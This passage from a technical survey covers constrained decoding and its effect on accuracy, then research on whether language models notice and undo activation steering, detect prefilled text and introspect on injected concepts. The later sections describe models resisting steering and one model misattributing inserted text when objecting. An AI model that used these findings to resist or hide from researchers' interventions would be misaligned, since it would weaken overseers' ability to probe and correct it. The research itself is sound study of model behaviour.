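3. List the legal tokens. A token is legal if at least one valid text begins with the reply so far plus that token.
4. Set the probability of every other token to zero.
5. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and draw a token.
6. Pass the token to the parser, which updates its state, and return to step 2 until the text is complete.

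If L is the set of legal tokens, steps 4 and 5 change the probability of a legal token i from p(i) to

p′(i) = p(i) / α, with α = Σ_{j∈L} p(j)

Here α is the total probability that the model gave to legal tokens. Van Deventer and colleagues used the same rescaling when they banned "Okay" and "Alright", but a grammar changes the list of banned tokens at every step. As *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out, the method works with any model that gives access to its next-token probabilities, and with any way of choosing tokens from them.

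Suppose the question about Peru comes with a schema that allows one field, "capital", whose value is a string. Leaving out spaces, the reply goes through these states:

| Text so far | State of the parser | Legal next |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | start | `{` |
| `{` | inside the object | `"capital"` |
| `{"capital"` | after the field name | `:` |
| `{"capital":` | before the value | `"` |
| `{"capital":"` | inside the value | text or `"` |
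| `{"capital":"Lima` | inside the value | text or `"` |
| `{"capital":"Lima"` | after the value | `}` |
| `{"capital":"Lima"}` | finished | end-of-turn marker |

The model has a real choice only inside the value, where "Cusco" would be just as valid. (A mask that leaves only a few possible answers can also force an opinion out of a model, which a later section discusses.)

At a temperature of zero, a correct mask never changes a reply that would have been valid without it. Every token in such a reply is legal and has the highest logit, so it still has the highest logit after the mask removes the illegal tokens.

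The table moves one grammar symbol at a time, but a model's tokens don't always match these symbols. One token may cover two symbols, such as `{"`, and another may cover half a field name. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes this mismatch as the main source of complexity in such programs. A mask that allows only `{` at the start forbids `{"`, even though that token can begin valid JSON, and forces the model to split the text in an unusual way. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, found that masks that ignore this mismatch can make answers significantly less accurate.

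### Why nested formats need a stack

A fixed list of states, like the one in the table, is enough when the schema fixes how deeply objects and lists can nest, but not for JSON in general. After `{"cities":["Lima","Cusco"`, the next symbol must be a comma or "]". A "}" would be invalid here, although it was valid after the string "Lima" in the first example. The parser therefore has to keep track of which brackets are still open.

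The parser keeps this information on a stack, a list from which it removes the newest item first. When the reply opens a bracket, the parser adds the matching closing bracket to the stack, and the only legal closing bracket is the one on top. In the example, the stack holds "}" with "]" on top of it. Once the model writes "]", the parser removes it from the stack, and "}" becomes legal.

Without the stack, the machine would need a separate state for every combination of open brackets. With two kinds of bracket, there are 1,024 combinations at a depth of ten, and no finite list of states covers every depth. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, call a machine with only states a finite-state automaton and one that also has a stack a pushdown automaton.

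### An attempt to steer towards JSON

The best-documented case of steering failing to produce valid syntax is in a blog post, *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON*. Panahi (2026) tried several ways to get valid JSON from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model with about 500 million parameters and no instruction tuning. The task was to find personal information in a text, such as names and email addresses, and return it as a list of objects with two fields each.

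| Method | Valid JSON (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, untouched | 86.8 | 7.7 |
| Base model, steered | 24.4 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 96.6 | 91.2 |

F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of real items that the model finds. The base model's JSON was usually valid, but its contents were mostly wrong, with an F1 of 7.7%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples corrected both the JSON and its contents.

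The steering vector was a difference in means from 100 pairs of examples, added at layers 12 to 15 of 24. Steered replies had quotation marks in the wrong places, as in `"text: john@example.com, label": email`. Steering also made the results worse on fine-tuned models, which had already learned the format, at every strength that Panahi tried. Adding the vector to a fully fine-tuned model left 36.8% of its replies valid, and adding it during fine-tuning left 31.6%.

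The contrast examples are the weakest part of the experiment. The positive ones were well-formed JSON with correct contents, and the negative ones were malformed or had the wrong contents, so the vector mixes syntax with accuracy. Malformed examples also break in different ways, with a missing quotation mark in one and a missing bracket in another, so their differences from good JSON may have little in common. The examples were also finished outputs, which Ye and colleagues found to be a poor source of vectors.

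Panahi concludes that steering suits meaning but not syntax, and tested this by steering the same model towards formality, technical vocabulary and helpfulness. Formality and vocabulary hardly changed. Helpfulness rose from 1.84 to 2.18 out of 5 at the best strength, with a p-value of 0.042 from 50 prompts, which would not be significant after a standard correction for three tests. Since other researchers have steered models towards a style without much trouble, the vectors or the model may have been unsuitable for any kind of steering. If so, the JSON result is weaker evidence about syntax than it seems. It also comes from one author and one small model, whereas Stolfo and colleagues' format vectors raised compliance in larger, instruction-tuned models.

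### Why a constant push can fail at syntax

There is still good reason to expect a constant vector to cause format errors. In the Peru example, "Sure" has a logit of 5, "The" 3 and "{" 1. Suppose a vector adds 6 to the logit of "{" at every step. At the opening, this raises the probability of "{" from 1.6% to about 87%, as intended. The next symbol must be a quotation mark. If the quotation mark has a logit of 3 at that step and "{" has −1, the probability of "{" is about 2% without the vector. Adding 6 raises it to 88%, so the reply probably begins with "{{", which is not valid JSON.

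Weakening the vector doesn't solve the problem, because no constant amount works at both steps. At a temperature of zero, the vector must add more than 4 for "{" to outscore "Sure" at the opening, but less than 4 for the quotation mark to outscore "{" at the next step.

Real steering vectors don't shift logits so uniformly, partly because later layers alter their effect from token to token. A method that varies the strength by token, such as PSR, could in principle steer at the first point and not at the second. It would then need to detect how far the reply has progressed through the format, which the parser does in constrained decoding.

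Panahi goes further and argues that an open quotation mark or a count of open brackets isn't a direction in activation space. The fine-tuned model is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. It produced valid JSON 96.6% of the time without a parser, so its activations must carry some record of which quotation marks and brackets are open. But a vector that stays the same throughout the reply can't supply that record.

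### What the mask added and what the repairs added

The post's main result is 100% valid JSON with constrained decoding, but three steps contributed to it. A mask constrained the fine-tuned model's output. If the output still didn't parse, a repair program tried to fix it. If that failed too, the program returned an empty list, which is valid JSON. Because of this last step, the pipeline would score 100% even if the model wrote nonsense.

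Without the mask, the fine-tuned model produced valid JSON for 98.0% of the 500 test texts in this comparison. With the mask, 13.8% of replies needed repair, so at most 86.2% were valid as generated. Panahi doesn't report how many replies ended up as empty lists.

So the mask seems to have made the raw output less valid. A correct mask can't do that at a temperature of zero, the setting used here. Panahi attributes the repairs to replies that reached the limit of 512 tokens. If the unmasked run had the same limit, the mask must have made many replies longer. The published code contains other possible causes. It allows no space after a colon or a comma, although the target format has spaces there. It checks only the first character of each token, and it accepts "]" straight after a comma, which JSON forbids. The code as printed never updates the parser's state, so it can't be exactly the code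 that produced the results.

The contents also became less accurate, with F1 falling from 0.900 to 0.858. This was almost entirely because the pipeline missed more of the real items (recall fell from 0.876 to 0.806, precision only from 0.924 to 0.918), as would happen if lists were truncated or emptied. Each reply also took 82% longer. These results, including the 100%, are not evidence for or against masking with a well-tested parser.

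### How masking distorts the model's choice

Masking differs from sampling replies and keeping only the valid ones, because the mask depends only on whether a token can lead to a valid reply, not on how likely it is to. Prefilling, by contrast, amounts to keeping only the sampled replies that begin with the prefill.

Suppose 90% of a model's outputs start with A, but only 1% of those are valid. The other 10% start with B, and 90% of those are valid.

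| First token | Probability (%) | Valid outputs (%) | Share of all valid outputs (%) | Probability with a mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 90 |
| B | 10 | 9.0 | 90.9 | 10 |

Both tokens are legal, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities, and the model picks A 90% of the time. Sampling without the mask and discarding invalid outputs would give A only 9% of the time. After A, the mask removes 99% of the probability at later steps, which makes each valid output that starts with A 100 times as likely as it was without the mask, while valid outputs that start with B become only 1.1 times as likely.

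This can happen in an ordinary schema. If a field accepts only "Peru" and "New Zealand", and the model is about to write "New York", the mask allows "New". The model must then continue with "Zealand", even if "Peru" was its second most likely answer.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, define the goal as sampling each valid output in proportion to its original probability. To do this token by token, one has to weight each candidate by its chance of ending well:

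q(i) ∝ p(i) · c(i)

Here c(i) is the probability that the model, sampling without a mask, would complete a valid output after token i. In the example, A gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which gives the correct shares of 9.1% and 90.9%. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the same weighting from Bayes' rule. An ordinary mask in effect treats every nonzero c(i) as 1.

A toy grammar shows how large the distortion can be. It accepts 17 strings: 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1. If a model considers them all equally likely, 00000 should come up one time in 17. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates that with a mask it comes up half the time, because a reply that starts with 0 can only become 00000. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B for a binary string ending in 1. It complied about 90% of the time when unconstrained, but only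 30% of the time with this grammar as a mask, although eight of the valid strings end in 1.

The exact value of c(i) is out of reach, since it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues estimate it with a method called ASAp:

1. Sample an output with an ordinary mask.
2. At each step of that output, note how much probability the mask removed.
3. Lower the estimates of c along that path accordingly.
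4. Sample again with the new estimates, and repeat.

After drawing 00000 once, the method estimates that a string starting with 0 is very unlikely to fit the format, so it rarely starts with 0 again. The estimates converge to the true values, but slowly. In some tests with Mistral 7B, 2,000 samples barely brought the results closer to the target. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls the algorithm impractical for this reason and proposes a different sampling method.

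Removing the distortion doesn't always produce more correct answers. On one programming problem, ASAp gave a correct program in 1,588 of 2,000 samples and ordinary masking in 12. On another, ASAp gave 69 correct programs and masking gave 363. The two methods solved nearly the same set of problems overall. The correction restores the model's own relative probabilities for valid outputs, and these can favor incorrect programs.

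### The dispute over accuracy

Two papers from 2026 tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and reached opposite conclusions. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition maths (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with and without a mask to enforce the format.

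Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking the tokens that would break the format lowered it by another 1.6. The mask raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these the effect appeared with the request alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the prompt. Replies in a required format were usually shorter than free ones, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length had changed most.

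On maths in JSON, masking lowered some models' scores by more than the average. SmolLM3 3B lost 11.9 points from the request alone and 22.8 from the request and mask together, while Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 and 15.6. The two OLMo models and Nemotron 3 Nano lost little or nothing more when the mask was added.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, blame the mask. The table gives their results on MATH-500. The first two columns count all correct replies, and the third counts only correct replies that were also valid JSON. In the last column, the model wrote an unconstrained draft before producing masked JSON with the draft in its context.

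| Model | Plain question (%) | JSON requested (%) | JSON requested, valid only (%) | Mask (%) | Draft, then mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

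The request lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. But that comparison counts right answers even when the JSON is broken. If a program can read only valid JSON, the third column is the relevant baseline, and the mask did about as well as that baseline or slightly better in every model.

Reddy and colleagues explain the loss by the small value of α. Where the model would have begun with ordinary words, almost all the probability is on forbidden tokens, so the mask forces it to write text to which it gave very low probability. This differs from the distortion in the example with A and B. If every valid reply has to begin with `{"answer":"`, forcing those tokens has the same effect as prefilling them and leaves the relative probabilities of the valid replies unchanged. The harm comes from losing the text that the model would otherwise have written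 first.

Their own example fits this reading. The question asks for x in 3(2x − 1) = 81, and the schema has a single field for the answer. With the mask, the model wrote 27, the result of the first step, dividing 81 by 3. With a draft written without the mask in its context, it correctly wrote 14. Lee and colleagues' formats had a field for reasoning before the answer, which may be the main reason they found a smaller negative effect.

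Lack of room to reason before answering probably isn't the whole explanation. With a mask, Qwen2.5 14B still solved 86.4% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, which is surprisingly high for a model that has to answer at once. If its drafts were about as accurate as its plain answers, the model also lost 17 points when it copied its answers into JSON.

Scoring may account for some of that loss. Lee and colleagues found that an automatic check kept missing correct MATH-500 answers inside format markup, which inflated the measured loss, so they used a language model as the judge. Verma (2026) reports in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that three rules for extracting the answer from the same saved GSM8K replies produced accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%. Verma nonetheless sides with Reddy and colleagues, in a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request".

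### A proof that masking can't hurt, and its conditions

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions a mask never makes the correct answer less likely. Let y be the correct answer, and let α₁ to α_T be the values of α at each of its T tokens. Then

P_mask(y) = P(y) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_T) ≥ P(y)

because no α is greater than 1. The grammar must allow the correct answer, and the prompt and the reasoning before the answer must be the same with and without the mask.

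This is compatible with the distortion. In the example with A and B, the mask raises the probability of a valid output starting with B from 9% to 10%, while grammar-aligned decoding would raise it to 91%. If the correct answer starts with B, the mask helps a little, but far less than grammar-aligned decoding would. The proof doesn't contradict Reddy and colleagues either, because it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure and doesn't cover a mask that prevents the reasoning.

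In the experiments, one model reasoned freely about a puzzle (join the last letters of four names), and a second model extracted the answer from that text. Masking tokens that broke the answer format during extraction raised accuracy for all six models in the main comparison, by 2.8 to 5.8 points. But the mask also required exactly four letters, which gave the second model the length of the answer. Nguyen and colleagues report that this kind of information gave more consistent gains, up to 17.4 points, than enforcing the format alone.

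A mask can also force a model to reason in a particular way. Making every solution begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped on maths, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on problems from the AIME 2026 competition by 6.6 points.

### Which models lose most

Results conflict on whether format constraints hurt small or large models more. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a schema takes up more of a small model's limited capacity, and warns of what it calls "wrong answer, valid schema". In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a mask raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but lowered that of the very large Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%. For code, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a constraint closely matched to the target language helped Gemma 2 2B more than Qwen2.5 32B. Weak models produce more invalid output for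 a mask to correct, and that benefit may outweigh the extra burden on their capacity.

The effect of a mask may also depend on instruction tuning. Schall and de Melo gave eleven models questions whose answers appear in a passage. All six instruction-tuned models scored lower with a JSON mask, by 2 to 11 points. They report that base models often benefit, but only two of the five did on this test. Llama 3 8B rose from 42.5% to 59.6%, while OLMo 7B fell from 72.0% to 38.0%. The scoring accepted any reply that contained the answer, which favours the longer replies that models write without a mask.

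A mask works best when the prompt also asks for the format. When Schall and de Melo kept the mask but used a prompt written for ordinary text, the base version of Mistral 7B dropped from 71.5% to 4.6%, while the instruction-tuned version dropped only from 73.7% to 70.9%. Lee and colleagues left out the combination of a mask and a prompt with no format information because it produced incoherent output.

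The most reliable way to avoid the loss is to let the model reason before the mask applies. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second turn. This significantly improved accuracy over writing the format directly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Switching on built-in reasoning improved accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11. The closed models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average when they wrote JSON directly under a mask. GPT-5.4 nano also handled JSON well, but its maths accuracy fell by 59 points under an XML mask. It sometimes filled the answer field with a phrase such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a result.

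## Whether models notice and undo an intervention

A model cannot undo a mask, but it can return to the user's request after steering or a prefill has diverted it. Some models occasionally do this and even announce it ("Wait, I made a mistake!"). A model can recover just by reading the odd text already in its reply, so recovery is only weak evidence that it has noticed a change to its activations.

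### Restarting an answer under steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and added an unrelated SAE feature to the residual stream at every token of the reply. For each question, they excluded the 100 features most active in a normal answer. They also excluded features with abstract labels, because models have more trouble recognising these features as out of place. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts at an answer would score about 30 out of 100. The average without steering was 91.

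Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the attempts. It counted a second attempt only where the model explicitly wrote that it was starting over, and the researchers counted a recovery only if the last attempt scored higher than the first.

Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4% of its replies and recovered in 3.8%. The other four models (Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2) started over in at most 1.2% and recovered in less than 1%. With steering switched off, none of the 7,892 replies started over.

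In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability while researchers steered it with a feature for body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, although the second still mentioned Snell's law, a rule from optics.

Llama 3.3 70B may stand out because of where it was steered rather than because of its size. The researchers steered it at 41% of its depth, compared with 48% to 62% for the other models, which left more layers to counteract the change. They chose that layer partly because recoveries were clearer there.

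The count also leaves out any model that returns to the topic without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second scoring method that counted silent returns, but it was unreliable. Replies it rated 8 or more out of 10 got an average of 3.3 from a human rater.

The model recovered most often at steering strengths just below the chosen level. Stronger steering produced repetitive text, from which the model seldom recovered. The source of the vector mattered little. With vectors made from random Wikipedia article titles, Llama 3.3 70B recovered in 3.6% of 278 replies.

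Instructing the model in the prompt to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting had a much larger effect. Restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of replies, and recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts led to a better answer with or without the instruction, so the instruction made attempts to recover more frequent but no more successful. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also increased restarts without changing their success rate.

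### The same text without the steering

A steered model that restarts its reply might have detected the disturbance in its activations, or it might only have read what it had written. To tell these apart, McKenzie and colleagues took the opening of an off-topic reply that Llama 3.3 70B had written under steering, prefilled it as the start of a new reply, and let the same model continue without steering.

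| Condition | Replies with a restart (%) | Restarts that improved the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, 500 characters prefilled | 7.0 | about 95 |
| Unsteered, 1,100 characters prefilled | 13.5 | about 95 |
| Unsteered, 1,500 characters prefilled | 11.3 | about 95 |
| Unsteered, 2,000 characters prefilled | 11.9 | about 95 |
| Steered throughout, no prefill | 2–3 | about 50 |

The unsteered model restarted several times as often as the steered one, even though it had no disturbance to detect, so reading the off-topic text is enough to cause a restart. Steering seems to hinder correction both by making a restart less likely and by pulling the new attempt off topic too. Multiplying the two columns gives a successful correction in roughly 7% to 13% of the prefilled replies and 1% to 1.5% of the steered ones.

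The steered rate here is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because the comparison needed long off-topic openings, which excluded questions where the model corrected itself early. The researchers also kept only a rough range for the steered condition. The difference is still too large for these problems to explain easily.

Despite the control result, the steered model may still have some internal sign of trouble. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 SAE features whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers shuffled among questions. Removing these features during steering cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas removing random features of similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%. As a group, the 26 features were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of corrected replies as in replies that needed no correction.

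But a model that only reads its text and compares it with the question must also represent a mismatch somewhere, so we would expect it to have such features too. About half of the features were more active when the answer matched the question. A repeat with new questions also gave fewer recoveries, but the counts were 12 and 9, out of about 240 replies per condition.

### Staying on topic after the restart

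Once Llama 3.3 70B has restarted, the vector is still active at every token, so the model has to keep writing about the question against a constant push. The new on-topic text might be what keeps it there, since models tend to continue what they have begun. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 successful recoveries by scoring text written under steering in three situations:

- With no opening supplied, the text scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance.
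- After a prefilled on-topic opening, as long as the text that had followed the model's own correction, it scored 30.4.
- After the model's own correction, it scored 54.5.

On-topic context therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. This is why the researchers treat noticing and staying on course as separate abilities. Reading explains noticing, but it only partly explains staying on course. The correction may be unusually effective context because it states that the previous topic was wrong, or the restart may activate other internal processes.

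Selection may explain at least some of the remaining half. The 447 cases were all successes by definition, so the text after the model's own correction had already passed a quality test, while the prefilled continuations were new attempts that could fail. A fairer comparison would keep each correction phrase, generate new text after it under the same steering and score all the results, including those that drifted off again.

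### Recognising words the model did not write

A model that writes "I made a mistake" is treating the off-topic text as its own error. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* directly tests whether models instead recognise that somebody else wrote the inserted text. The researchers began with 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to all seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text arguing for the other option as the start of the model's reasoning, the first 25 words or so of its answer, or a complete earlier reply.

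The experiment measured resistance by whether the model ended up with its usual preference despite the intervention, and detection by asking the model afterwards whether all the earlier assistant text was its own.

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged some of the text as not its own in 34% of cases with inserted reasoning, 35% of those with an inserted opening and 9% of those with an inserted earlier reply. It never did so in untouched conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the inserted reasoning and 66% of the inserted openings. The three open-weight models in this test, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing.

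The open-weight models sometimes returned to their usual preference. In all eight models tested, the odds of this were at least 6.5 times as high when the inserted text argued against that preference as when it agreed with it. A model can do this without knowing who wrote the text, since a stable preference is enough to return it to its usual answer. Across models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. With a forced opening, Opus 4.5 disowned the text but went along with it in 28% of cases. With an inserted earlier reply, it did that in only 4% of cases, and in 28% it changed its answer back without disowning the text.

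On questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus 4.5 rejected the direction of inserted reasoning 87% of the time, up from 49% on the harmless choices. But its detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or called the inserted text its own overthinking.

### What rewording changes

The style of inserted text affects detection much more than it affects resistance. The researchers had other models reword the text while keeping its argument. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. If a model had previously detected one insertion in ten, multiplying its odds by 4.7 would raise that to about one in three, and multiplying them by 22.7 would raise it to about seven in ten. Rewording did not increase detection by Gemini 3 Flash, and it had little consistent effect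 on resistance in any model.

Insertions are harder to detect when they imitate the target model's style. When the model writing the insertions was first shown five of the target's real replies, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%.

They also tried rewriting the insertions in pirate talk, in capitals with many exclamation marks, and in "uwu", a cutesy internet style. The table shows how often each model then wrote that the text was not its own.

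| Model | Pirate talk (%) | Capitals (%) | "Uwu" style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.2 | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.7 | 19.5 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3 | 55.5 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 | 3.6 | 42.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3 | 1.0 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 |

Gemma 3 27B can evidently disown inserted text when the style is strange enough, so its near-zero rate of disowning ordinary insertions does not reflect a complete inability. Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3 accepted nearly every insertion, including a preference for blockbusters written in pirate speech.

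Opus 4.5 did worse when the researchers asked whether it had written every word but didn't mention tampering, and much better when it could reason before answering. Some of its success depended on accidental formatting clues. In one experiment, the evaluation software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited those tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own.

In a second test, fourteen models, including Llama and Mistral models, read the same 198 conversations and rated how likely it was that someone had inserted one of the assistant messages. The researchers had replaced that message in some of the conversations. The score is the probability that a replaced message gets a higher rating than an original one, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80. Mistral Small 24B scored 0.60, Llama 3.1 70B 0.58 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.51. GPT-4.1 Mini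 scored 0.34, so it usually rated the original messages as more suspicious. Because the original messages came from existing datasets, the test measures whether a model can spot a message that doesn't match its neighbours, which a model could do without knowing its own style.

When the researchers only asked for the conversation to continue, every model mentioned tampering in less than 1% of replies. Llama 3.3 70B restarted far more often than that, in 7% to 13.5% of prefilled replies, but those openings were plainly off topic, and a model can restart without detecting that someone else wrote the opening.

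Text that a model didn't write can also affect its predictions without the model mentioning it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five instruction-tuned models read their own and one another's replies to 20 prompts, and measured the entropy of their next-token probabilities. Each model was most certain when reading its own replies. In further tests, this difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B didn't show it. Low-probability tokens partly explain the difference, since steering Llama towards its internal representation of a surprising token made its next prediction less certain.

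### The disowned word

A model can judge whether a word was its own in two ways. It can reread the conversation and work out what it would have said, or it can draw on activations from before the word appeared, which may already encode a planned answer. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish these in Anthropic's Claude models:

1. Show the model a sentence and ask for the first word that comes to mind.
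2. Prefill the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. Ask whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident.
4. Repeat the test with a vector for "bread" added to the activations at the sentence, before the prefilled word.

When asked about a prefilled word, the models typically called it an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 did so significantly less often, over 50 pairs of sentence and word, when a vector for that word was added before the prefill. It sometimes said it had intended the word and made up a reason for it. Adding a vector for a different word did not have this effect, and neither did adding the right vector after the prefill, at the question about intent. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects of the models tested.

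The two controls show that the answer depends on what the activations contained before the forced word, but not that the model remembers an intention. Adding a vector for bread to the activations at the sentence could make the model represent the sentence as related to bread. If the model then re-evaluated its answer, "bread" would fit. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the vector hadn't replaced the text, but it could have changed what the model associated with the text.

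G. and Lindsey ran the closest counterpart with an open-weight model. They gave Llama 3.1 70B open-ended requests in five subject areas and prefilled the start of each reply. For example, they asked it to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and began the reply with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone had prefilled its answer. It gave "prefilled" a probability between 56% and 99% across the five areas. When they replaced the stored attention keys and values for the user's request with those from a request for the prefilled subject, such as one to describe haggis, the probability fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth. A similar swap could also make the model label an answer as prefilled when it had generated the whole answer itself.

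The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the comparison must take place when the model gives its verdict. The swap also replaces much more than a single concept. With the keys and values of a different question in place, it is as if the prompt had asked for haggis, and "Haggis is" becomes an ordinary reply. The result shows that the verdict depends on how well the answer fits the stored question, but not whether the model had stored a plan.

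Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without any forced word. They added a concept vector during the first exchange of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. With an added document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%.

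The same document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, lowering its accuracy from 75% to 38%. Qwen was about as accurate when the prompt wrongly said that someone had changed its weights, so it couldn't identify the kind of change. Injection also shifted Qwen's answers to tricky factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. The model seems to detect something unusual in the earlier text, and the prompt largely determines whether it reports this.

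Training can make such reports far more reliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cites a version of Qwen2.5-32B that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned to notice steering. It detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. The paper questions whether such detection involves any representation of the model's own state, since a model could learn to report that something is irregular without one. The models in these experiments answered a question about the vector, but a correct answer doesn't cancel the vector's effect, and nobody measured whether the models could cancel it.

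### The forecast that steering will stop working

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that simple steering vectors will soon fail on capable models. A model can recover from steering that is too weak, but becomes incoherent if the steering is too strong. The post argues that the range of useful strengths in between will shrink as models improve and eventually disappear.

Its main evidence is a small test on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The author took the difference between a model's activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in one sentence, and used it to steer the model's answer to "what type of bird is a caracara?" (a falcon). Steering could make the smaller models answer "owl" while they still did reasonably well on five simple coding questions. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two more factual questions, tried on the three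 smaller models, there was also less room for steering as model size increased.

The test used a weak vector on a hard case for steering. The vector came from a single pair of words, and the author recorded the activations at the word itself, which is a poor source according to Ye and colleagues' results. The author also thinks that a specific false fact is unusually hard to steer towards, perhaps because larger models store facts more redundantly. If so, the larger Gemma models weren't noticing and correcting anything, and the test provides little evidence about the kind of resistance that Llama 3.3 70B showed.

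Resistance to steering is rare so far. Fewer than 4% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies contained an announced recovery, even when the steering vector had nothing to do with the question. Steering towards politeness gives the model no off-topic text to notice, so recoveries should be rarer still, although McKenzie and colleagues didn't test this. The vectors that Wu and colleagues trained also didn't fall noticeably further behind prompting on the larger of their two Gemma 3 models than on the smaller one.

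The forecast could still be right despite these low rates. They come from models released in 2024, and adding one sentence to the prompt nearly quadrupled the highest rate. None of the five was a reasoning model. Reasoning models often stop and correct themselves even without steering, so they may well recover more often. McKenzie and colleagues also cite work on Llama 2 in which difference-in-means steering was less effective in larger models.

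Several commenters on the post replied that better vectors, or edits at more layers, could keep up with larger models. The author accepts that this may happen but considers it a worse position, because anyone who relied on steering for safety would have to keep finding new methods.

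## What a forced answer shows about the model

Researchers use forced replies as evidence about what a model knows or prefers. They restrict it to a few fixed answers, write the first words of its reply, or add a steering vector to its activations. Forcing can bring out knowledge that the model would have withheld. It can also produce an opinion where the model had none, since a model that can write only "yes" or "no" will give one of those answers to any question.

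### A majority made from a tenth of the replies

Suppose someone asks a model whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Without intervention, it answers "It depends" 90% of the time, "yes" 6% and "no" 4%. A researcher who wants a clear answer masks everything except "yes" and "no". These two answers had a combined probability, α, of 0.10 before masking. Rescaling raises "yes" to 60% and "no" to 40%, and at a temperature of zero the model answers "yes" every time.

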